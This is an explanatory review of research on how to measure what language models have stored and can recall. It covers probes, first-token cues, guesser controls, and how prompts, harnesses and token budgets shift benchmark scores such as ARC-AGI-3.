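Language models do badly on obscure facts, and researchers have usually explained this as a limit on how much a model can store. To test whether recall also contributes, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages they used. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Among the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points.

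So this model's difficulty with rare facts was mostly in recall. Thinking also raised recall more for rare facts (20 points) than for popular ones (11 points). The pattern didn't hold for the three smallest Gemma models, in which storage was still a major limit. Page visits are an imperfect measure of how often a fact appeared in training, since a little-read page may describe something that many other websites cover.

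### Reversed questions and recognition

Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. They called this the reversal curse. It also appears in WikiProfile, where GPT-5 could directly recall 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts on direct questions but only 74 per cent on reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

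In the multiple-choice versions, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. The models could often recognize an answer they couldn't produce. Blind guessing can't explain this, because a model that picked at random from the four options would get more than half of its eight responses right on only about 3 per cent of questions, and it would have to do so for both wordings.

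Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions and fail only to recall it in one. However, the answer choices may turn a reverse question into a direct one. A model that can go from the novel to Agnes Rowe, but not from her to the novel, could check whether each listed title leads to her name. It would then pick the right novel without having stored the reverse link. The multiple-choice results are good evidence that the fact is in the parameters, but weaker evidence about how it is stored.

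Letting a model think before it answers reduces the problem. Thinking raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. The model may be able to do something like the check described above, by listing possible titles and seeing which it associates with Rowe.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

It isn't obvious why thinking should help a model answer a question such as where the band Oasis played its first concert, since there is nothing to calculate. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations: thinking might make the model's answers more varied, so the right one comes up more often by chance; it might let the model infer the answer from other facts; or it might help the model recall the stored fact.

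In models trained to think, thinking raised both the number of questions they got right at least once in eight tries and the number they got right nearly every time. More varied answers would have raised only the first number, so variety can't be the whole explanation. Three Gemma models that had no such training, and were only instructed to reason step by step, got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently.

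Inference is harder to rule out. A model that hasn't encoded where Oasis first played might remember that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there where new bands performed, and so guess the Boardwalk. Such inference should work whether or not the model has encoded the fact, while recall can work only if it has. Thinking recovered 40–65 per cent of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20 per cent of the facts they hadn't encoded. For GPT-5, the figures in the table of profiles give 21.5 / (21.5 + 12.2), or 64 per cent, for encoded facts and 0.8 / (0.8 + 4.0), or 17 per cent, for the others.

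This favours recall but doesn't prove it. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that hasn't stored where Oasis first played may also lack the other facts about Manchester clubs that it would need to infer the answer. They prefer recall mainly because it is the simpler explanation for questions that need only one fact.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied the mechanism more directly. They used models in which a tester can switch thinking on or off without changing the stored facts, and asked 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Thinking increased the proportion of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 tries. For Qwen3-32B, it nearly doubled this proportion on SimpleQA-Verified. Thinking helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, although there were too few complex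 questions for a precise comparison.

They then replaced the thinking of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler contains no information, but accuracy still rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the benefit didn't come just from switching the model into its thinking mode. The filler probably helped because a model does more computation when there are more tokens before its answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, and longer filler made the results worse.

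Filler never fully matched real thinking, so Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the content of the thinking also matters. They extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking and removed any that gave the answer. They then gave the remaining facts to the same model with thinking switched off. It did considerably better with them than with meaningless text of similar length.

One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list, and it still answered correctly without thinking. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. They call this effect factual priming, because related facts make the answer easier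 to recall.

Some of this help may be more direct than the name suggests. The researchers removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list of facts. A list of nine kings also lets the model rule out nine wrong answers, which is partly inference. But the model produced these cues from its own parameters, so the process still counts as an unaided test of what it has stored.

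The cues can also be wrong. On SimpleQA-Verified, Gekhman and colleagues found that 41.4 per cent of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was true, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions lead to more errors in both the thinking and the answer. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

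In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four models that think by default, with and without an added instruction to think step by step. They concluded that the models don't do their best thinking about stored facts unless told to, and that further training with rewards for right answers can improve this thinking. Better thinking may therefore help the strongest models recall some of the 11–12 per cent of facts that they failed to recall in WikiProfile.

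### Evidence from inside the model

All the tests so far depend on what a model outputs. Researchers who have access to a model's parameters can also look at its hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing a token. They can train a small program called a probe to predict from these numbers whether an answer is correct. If the probe identifies right answers that the model doesn't give, the model may have stored facts that don't appear in its output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues call this hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* (2025).

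To compare a probe with a model's outputs, they needed a measure of knowledge that works for both. They took a set of possible answers to a question and formed every pair of a correct and an incorrect one. Knowledge, K, is the proportion of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

K = (1/|Ω|) Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, b)]

Ω is the set of pairs, each with a correct answer a and an incorrect answer b. S is any method of scoring an answer to the question q. The bracketed term is 1 if a scores higher than b and 0 otherwise. If K is 1, every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one.

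One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table gives three scores for each of six answers: the probability that the model Gemma-2-9B would generate the answer, the probability that it would call the answer correct when asked, and the output of a probe.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
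|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones makes eight pairs, and only the probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight. It did so even though it gave "Volvo Buses" less than an even chance of being right and "Volvo" only 8 per cent. The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 tries.

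Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They tested three small models of the 2024 generation, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For every model and every type of question, the probe gave a higher K than any measure based on outputs. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, which would be a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70, for example. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama.

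In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model had never produced it in 1,000 samples and the researchers had added it to the list. The figure was 7.2 per cent when they counted only cases in which no sampled answer was correct, the model gave the right answer a probability below 1 per cent, and the probe ranked all the answers perfectly. Some of these cases may be luck, since a probe that ranked at random would put the right answer first a fifth of the time if the samples contained only four different wrong answers.

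These hidden answers are of little use to someone who only samples from the model. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have been 32.0 per cent if the right answer had always been among the candidates, but only someone who already knew the answer could have added it.

### Whether the probe adds knowledge of its own

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on answers they had labelled as right or wrong, so it might have learned some facts from the labels instead of reading them from the model. To guard against this, they used a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. They also kept the test questions out of its training data and made sure that, for example, a person in a training question about marriage wasn't the answer to a test question. Increasing the training data from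 1,000 to 2,000 questions made little difference, which would be surprising if the probe were mainly learning facts from the labels.

The researchers also trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer, with one right and one wrong answer to each. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model was familiar with a topic rather than whether an answer was right.

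These steps make it unlikely that the probe had learned who is married to whom. But it could still have learned general signs of a right answer, such as what the names of record labels tend to look like. The probe was also trained on 2,000 questions, while the output-based measures had no training on the task, so part of the 40 per cent gap may come from that training. The results show that the hidden states contain information that helps separate right answers from wrong ones, but not that the model could use this information by itself.

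Probe results may also depend on wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, changed their word order or translated them, then tested whether probes could still tell true statements from false ones. With simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored a true statement above a false one in at least 96 per cent of pairs. The probes did worse as the text became less like the model's training data. The researchers had trained new probes on the altered text, so the drop reflected a weaker signal in the hidden states and wasn't just a result of using probes on unfamiliar text.

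Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between the article's wording and everyday wording in any of their 104 comparisons. The results are compatible because an everyday question is still ordinary English, while a sentence full of typos or in an odd word order is much less like most training text. Together they suggest that a model can still access a fact after normal rewording, but that its access can also depend on how familiar the text is.

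This dependence on context may also explain hidden knowledge. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context might bring out facts that seem accessible only through hidden states. The model that never answered "Volvo Buses" might easily produce the name at the end of a paragraph about the history of Volvo's coaches. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question and no surrounding text, so their results don't rule this out.

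Researchers could test this by taking the questions whose right answers the probe ranked first but the models never gave, and showing the same models an article's text up to each answer. If the models completed the text correctly, the facts would count as encoded without a probe. Text completion would therefore also be useful for commercial models, whose hidden states outsiders usually can't inspect. If the models still failed, the probe might have detected facts that the models can't recall from either the question or the article, or it might have ranked the answers using something it learned in its own training.

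## How much of the answer did the hint supply?

The text-completion test gives a model a strong cue, and a right answer after any strong cue may come from memory or from a guess that the cue made easier. (A leading question in court raises the same doubt about a witness.)

### The information in a cue

Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, all equally likely, and a cue leaves only 20 of them. Information theory measures this narrowing in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. The cue carries

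log₂(1,000 / 20) = log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits

Identifying one answer among 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of information, and a cue that narrows the choice to 20 supplies more than half of it. A guesser with no stored knowledge would be right 0.1 per cent of the time without the cue and 5 per cent of the time with it. On 200 cued questions, this guesser would get about 10 right on average and would have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting 20 or more. A cued score is therefore evidence of stored knowledge only if it is well above 5 per cent.

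A tester can also estimate how much knowledge a higher score represents. Suppose that, given the cue, a model always answers correctly if it has stored the fact and guesses blindly if it hasn't. If k is the share of facts it has stored and g is the guesser's score, the model's expected score s is

s = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

A score of 43 per cent would mean that the model had stored (0.43 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 40 per cent, of the facts.

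With real questions, g is hard to work out because some answers are more likely than others and most guessers know something about the subject. For example, the question "Which city hosted the 1900 Summer Olympics?" might come with the cue "P". Paris is the only Summer Games host that begins with P, so anyone who knows the list of hosts could answer correctly without knowing which city hosted in 1900.

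### Cueing with the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues measured how many wrong answers a one-token cue can correct. They asked a model a factual question, began its response with the first token of the correct answer, and let the model continue with the most probable token at each step. In the comparison condition, the model got the same prompt without the cue.

The tests covered 16 open models, which anyone can download, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 families. They range from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and none is among the strongest models of 2026. The questions came from three English collections. The main results leave out questions with one-token answers, about a tenth of the total, because the cue would give the whole answer.

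The cue corrected between 22 and 49 per cent of each model's errors, and at least 40 per cent in all but the three weakest models. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, got 4,628 of 12,253 questions wrong without a cue, and the cue corrected 46 per cent of these errors. It also made 5.5 per cent of the model's right answers wrong, so it corrected about five answers for each one it made wrong. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected a similar share of them.

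Another model graded the responses, and it might have favoured those that began correctly. To check this, one of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand. The model's grades matched 93 per cent of these labels, and it never marked a wrong answer as correct when the answer followed a cue.

Sok and colleagues then tried other openings. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by about 23 percentage points on average. The opening "Given the question, my answer is:" made almost no difference to Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy by 7–15 points, while the right token raised it by 9–23 points on the same questions.

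The gain therefore depends on what the cue contains. This doesn't show that the right token helps the model recall the answer, because a guesser with no stored facts would also do better with a true hint than with a false one. Part of the gain seems to come from the information in the cue. On a multilingual set of questions, Llama-3.1 70B gained 20 points in English and 18 in Korean, but only 9 in Russian. The first token in Russian is often a single letter, while a Korean character represents a whole syllable, which narrows the answer much more.

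### Answers the model could reach without the cue

Guessing is a less likely explanation if the cue only helps a model choose among answers it already rated as probable. For each question, Sok and colleagues listed the model's most probable first tokens, enough to make up 95 per cent of the total probability. The list included the first token of the correct answer in 43 per cent of Llama-3.1 8B's errors. The cue corrected 54 per cent of these errors.

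In the other 57 per cent of errors, the correct start wasn't on the list. The cue still corrected 40 per cent of them. When the researchers instead completed every start on the list and used the answer key to check whether any completion was right, they corrected only 25 per cent. The extra successes with the cue may have come from stored facts that the model wasn't about to recall, or from the information in the cue.

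The researchers also let the models think before answering, without a cue, and counted an earlier error as corrected if any of 16 attempts was right. Llama-3.1 8B corrected 59 per cent of its earlier errors this way. The cue corrected 60 per cent of the errors that thinking had corrected and 27 per cent of the others. For Llama-3.1 70B, the cue corrected 61 and 34 per cent respectively.

Sok and colleagues take success with thinking as a sign that the fact is encoded, a looser standard than the encoding test in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which allowed no thinking. The overlap in the errors the two methods correct is consistent with recall, but guessing could also produce it. If a question has only a few plausible answers, a guesser is more likely to find the right one, both in 16 attempts and from one token.

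### The crossed-cue control

Sok and colleagues tested the guessing explanation directly by comparing the correct start of an answer with a wrong start that should be equally useful to a guesser. A model asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might be given "P" for Paris or "L" for London. If it has stored nothing about the host, it should continue either start with equal confidence.

They used only questions for which the correct answer's first token was missing from the model's own list. They paired questions whose answers were of the same type, such as a person, a place or a date, and gave each question both the first token of its own answer and the first token of its partner's. Each token was therefore right for one question and wrong for the other. This cancels out the effect of tokens that almost always continue the same way, such as "Leon", which tends to become "Leonardo" whatever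 the question is.

They also matched the pairs by the probability the model assigned to each start before it was given a cue. The results below come from questions where the two probabilities differed by at most a factor of about 2.7. A model counts as more confident after one start than the other if its average uncertainty per token was lower in the text that followed. An answer counts as accurate if it exactly matches an accepted one.

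| Model | Questions | More confident after the correct start | Accuracy, no cue | Accuracy, more confident start | Accuracy, correct start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2,332 | 66.7% | 15.3% | 25.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,485 | 65.0% | 26.9% | 29.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 2,845 | 64.2% | 11.6% | 25.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1,760 | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.8% | 34.2% |

If the cues acted only as information, the models would be more confident after the correct start about 50 per cent of the time. They were more confident 60–67 per cent of the time, which is far too high to be chance with this many questions. The models followed correct and wrong cues at similar rates. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, changed its answer on 74 per cent of questions after the correct start and 78 per cent after the wrong one. The wrong start usually led to an answer of the right type, but almost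 never to the right answer.

We can roughly estimate how much stored knowledge this represents. Suppose a model is always more confident after the correct start if it has stored the fact, and is more confident half the time if it hasn't. A result of 60 per cent would mean that it had stored the answers to 20 per cent of the questions, and 67 per cent would mean about a third. The assumption is crude, but the estimate suggests that the model may not have stored the answers to many of the questions in this group.

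Partial knowledge could also explain some of the preference. A model that has stored only that a novelist was Russian might continue "Dost" more confidently than "Hem". Matching the probabilities partly prevents this, because such a model would already have given "Hem" a lower probability. The researchers also tried narrower types for Llama-3.1 8B, such as a city instead of a place. The model was more confident with the correct starts in 69 per cent of pairs, compared with 72 per cent for the broad types. Nobody checked the type labels by hand.

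A model rarely finds the correct start of an answer unaided, even when it continues that start more confidently. For each letter and digit, Sok and colleagues took the most probable first token beginning with that character and had Llama-3.1 8B complete it. At least one of the 36 completions was right for 64 per cent of the questions. However, choosing the completion with the highest overall probability raised accuracy only from 50.0 to 52.2 per cent. Beam search, a standard way of comparing several continuations at once, reached 53.0 per cent.

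The reason was usually the model's own first choice. When the model began with the wrong character, it continued from the right character more confidently than from a typical alternative 83 per cent of the time, but more confidently than from its own wrong character only 40 per cent of the time.

Sok and colleagues conclude that many factual errors are failures to recall the first token of a stored answer. They base this conclusion on the models' behaviour, not their hidden states, and only on questions with short answers. They don't claim that the cue correcting a particular error proves it was a recall failure, so they call such errors "cue-recoverable". They also don't claim that the models share a mechanism with people who have a word on the tip of their tongue. They don't offer the cue as a way to improve a working system, because whoever supplies the cue has to know the answer already.

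### Prompts that learn the answers

A prompt can also help a model guess an answer without containing any part of it. This problem arose with LAMA, a 2019 test in which a model fills the blank in sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". A badly worded sentence might fail to bring out a stored fact, so researchers treated the score as a minimum for what the model knew and searched automatically for better prompts. The search used other facts of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces. This seemed safe because knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born.

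Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that it wasn't safe. Their method, OptiPrompt, replaced the words of the prompt with lists of numbers and adjusted the numbers until the model BERT did well on the training facts. BERT scored 31.1 per cent on LAMA with prompts written by people and 48.6 per cent with OptiPrompt. They then tested how much of this a guesser could achieve with the same training facts.

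A program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact scored 17.3 per cent. Another, which had also learned which words in a name tend to go with which answers, scored 24.6 per cent. It got 62 per cent of manufacturers right, because many product names include the maker's, as in Chevrolet Impala and BMW M Coupe. Zhong and colleagues also tested a network with BERT's design but random parameters, which had stored no facts. Prompts found with OptiPrompt still produced some right answers from it.

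The optimized prompts often pushed BERT towards common answers. One prompt from an earlier method made it answer "bishop" to every question about the position a person had held. Antarctica was the correct answer to 72 per cent of the questions about continents. With OptiPrompt, BERT also placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

To see whether any of the improvement came from BERT, Zhong and colleagues split the test facts into those that a model could predict from the training data alone and those that it couldn't. On the 10,546 easy facts, OptiPrompt scored 75.6 per cent, compared with 41.5 per cent for prompts written by people. On the 23,493 harder facts, it scored 33.0 per cent, compared with 24.3 per cent. The gain on the harder facts, though smaller, suggests that better prompts brought out some stored knowledge, but Zhong and colleagues warn that these facts may also be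 predictable in ways they didn't test. The same problem can arise whenever a tester tunes a prompt, or the model itself, on questions similar to those in the test.

### Unintended cues

Testers can give cues without meaning to. In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small movements the questioner made unknowingly. Hans did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer.

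Questions in written tests can contain cues to their answers, much as a questioner's body language can. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features of the questions can predict the answers in some tests of language models. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) examines life-science tests in which a model should use evidence to predict an outcome. A model that saw only the names, without the evidence, was right 84.9 per cent of the time on 238 items. When asked what the records showed, instead of for a prediction, it was right 83.6 per cent of the time. It gave the same answer both times for 94 per cent of the items. The model probably recalled known outcomes from the names, so the test could reward memory when it was meant to measure the use of evidence.

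Feedback can also supply cues. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) compares some claims about reasoning to Clever Hans. If a person who knows the right answer keeps prompting until the model gives it, the model may only be guessing while the person steers it. He recommends asking who does the prompting, who checks the answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or only urge the model to try again. Telling the model to try again also gives it a cue if the tester does so only after wrong answers.

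In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much this cue helps. Earlier studies had reported that models could correct their own reasoning, but had used the answer key to decide when to stop asking for revisions. Huang and colleagues repeated this procedure with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then replaced the revisions with random guesses. The table shows the results on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question.

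| Procedure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.8% | 82.0% |
| Up to two revisions, with the answer key | 89.7% | 85.5% |
| Up to two random guesses, with the answer key | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| Two revisions, without the answer key | 41.8% | 80.0% |

The guesser's score follows from the number of options left. GPT-3.5 got 24.2 per cent of the questions wrong at first. With one option ruled out, a random guess corrects a quarter of these, which leaves 18.15 per cent wrong. The next guess is among three options and corrects a third of those, which brings the total correct to 87.9 per cent. GPT-3.5 did only slightly better than this when it revised its own answers, and GPT-4 did worse. After two more rounds, the guesser would be right every time.

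Both models scored lower after revising their answers without the answer key. The instructions to find problems with their answers may have suggested that the answers were wrong. Huang and colleagues think this pushed GPT-3.5 towards other options, many of which also seemed relevant to the question.

Newer models are better at correcting their own answers without feedback. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their answers without an answer key or other outside help. On logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, revision removed about 66 per cent of the errors on average and changed at most 2.1 per cent of the answers from right to wrong.

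Results on other tasks were mixed. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, two of the five models did slightly worse after revision. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue about 99 per cent of the time, and its score fell. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also found gains without outside feedback, though the gains were steadier with it. A tester who responds to every answer with the same request to revise doesn't reveal which answers are wrong, so these gains are better evidence of the models' own ability than the earlier ones.

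### Controls for a cued test

Suppose a model gets 600 questions wrong, then gets 270 of them right when given the first token of the correct answer. An evaluator should test the same 600 questions under four other conditions before crediting the model with stored knowledge. The table gives invented results.

| Condition | Right out of 600 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No cue, second attempt | 30 (5%) | The effect of trying again |
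| Random cue | 6 (1%) | The effect of adding any text |
| Wrong but plausible cue | 12 (2%) | The effect of any plausible start |
| Guesser given the right cue | 90 (15%) | How much the cue gives away |
| Model given the right cue | 270 (45%) | Recall and guessing together |

The condition with no cue matters because, if the evaluator samples the model's answers, the model will answer some of the failed questions correctly by chance on a second attempt. The evaluator should also cue the questions that the model originally answered correctly, since a cue can cause it to change a right answer to a wrong one.

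In this example, the random and wrong cues show that the cue's content matters, but only the guesser shows how much of the success could come from guessing. By the earlier formula, the model would have stored (0.45 − 0.15) / 0.85, or about 35 per cent, of the answers it first got wrong.

This estimate depends on having a realistic guesser. For multiple-choice questions, random guessing is a reasonable minimum. For open questions, a simple guesser can give the most common answer that fits the cue, as the programs in the LAMA experiment gave the most common answer for each kind of fact. A stronger guesser is the same model, given the question without the identifying detail. For *Middlemarch*, the tester could ask "Who wrote this Victorian novel?" and supply "George" as the cue. The model can then use what it has stored about Victorian novelists, but not the title. If it answers "Eliot" as often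 without the title as with it, its success with the cue is no evidence that it has stored who wrote *Middlemarch*.

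## How far do prompts, tools and repeated attempts change a measured score?

A cue raises a model's score by revealing part of the answer. Clearer instructions, tools and extra attempts usually reveal none of it, but some still change scores by tens of percentage points. The size of the effect depends on the model, the task and how answers are marked. Results from a few years ago are often a poor guide to current models.

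### Instructions and formatting

Early results suggested that prompting had large effects. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question could get a model to reason through several steps. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that small formatting changes could greatly alter a score.

Models that think by default seem much less sensitive to wording. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight such models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One prompt simply asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and eliminate each wrong option, and a third demanded only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 per cent respectively. It had little room to improve, but the two weakest models, which scored between 56 and 64 per cent, showed no significant difference either. The wording may have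 mattered so little because the models could think before answering under all three prompts.

A small test can make a prompt look more important than it is. On a newer 77-question exam, one of the weak models scored 53.2 per cent with the simplest prompt and 70.1 per cent with the letter-only prompt. On the 1,037 questions, the letter-only prompt lowered its score by half a percentage point.

Some sensitivity to prompt wording also comes from how the answers are marked. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports that scores vary much less between paraphrased prompts when another language model judges the answers. With a model as judge, the scores of two older models had a standard deviation of 1–2 percentage points.

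Testers sometimes score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the options, so the wording of each option can affect the score. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) finds that trying several wordings of only the correct option raises scores by 5–9 points. This gives the correct option extra chances to receive the highest probability, so a fair test has to reword the wrong options too.

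### Worked examples and thinking

Worked examples helped many older models but do less for newer ones. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested recent open models on mathematics and found that examples mainly made the output fit the expected format and didn't improve the reasoning of strong models.

Evaluators who add examples to a prompt to give a model its best chance may lower its score instead if the model thinks by default. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), researchers added worked solutions to the prompt, choosing ones relevant to each problem. Accuracy fell on competition mathematics and difficult science questions, and a 32-billion-parameter model did worse as they added more solutions.

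Thinking still affects accuracy. Ku could switch it off in only two of the eight models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and their accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points, mostly on logical reasoning. For a model that normally gets 98 per cent right, losing 8 points means making five times as many errors.

### Tools and the harness

A harness can have a much larger effect than wording. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which designed and runs the test. The test uses unfamiliar turn-based games. The model gets no instructions, so it has to explore each game and work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

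With the Standard harness, the model retains only what it writes in visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private thinking between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, this harness replaces earlier parts with a summary, which is called compaction. These are general features that OpenAI built for its models, and they contain no hints about the games.

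The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model thinks. The table compares the harnesses at each setting.

| Thinking effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same level of thinking effort, Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness, by margins ranging from 36 points at max effort to 80 at low. It even scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no thinking effort than with the Standard harness at max. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run that scored 62.7 per cent.

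OpenAI had already described the likely reason in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private thinking of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the thinking and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

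ARC Prize uses the Standard score for like-for-like comparisons of companies' models, because every model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Since those features supply no information about the games, Astra's score of 99.9 per cent is good evidence that it can play the games with them. But the score doesn't show how far Astra is ahead of a model tested with the Standard harness.

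Many news reports compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent, from OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that TNW had made the same mistake. With the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, about eight times Sol's score, not thirteen.

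Some harnesses contain help with the particular task. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built harness, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

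In another harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code, and during the test it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But because Astra wrote these tools itself, its success is stronger evidence of the model's ability than success with a solver that someone else had built into the harness.

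### Token budgets

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task, and a model that runs out fails even if it was close to a solution. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied this limit with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 can make good use of limits 10–50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

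Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling added 3 points, for example, gaining 9 points would require eight times as many tokens. AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that scores 5 per cent with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the same effect in other subjects. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger inference budgets and let them submit answers repeatedly.

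| Test | Subject | Usual token limit | Larger limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

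The software tests already had large limits, which may explain their small gains. HealthBench didn't have large limits, so lack of room probably wasn't what held the models back there. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems.

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points when the models learned whether each submission was right and 8.3 points when they didn't, so part of it came from feedback. Even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, which means they used the answer key to choose among the submissions. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of the tests.

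### The claim about training compute

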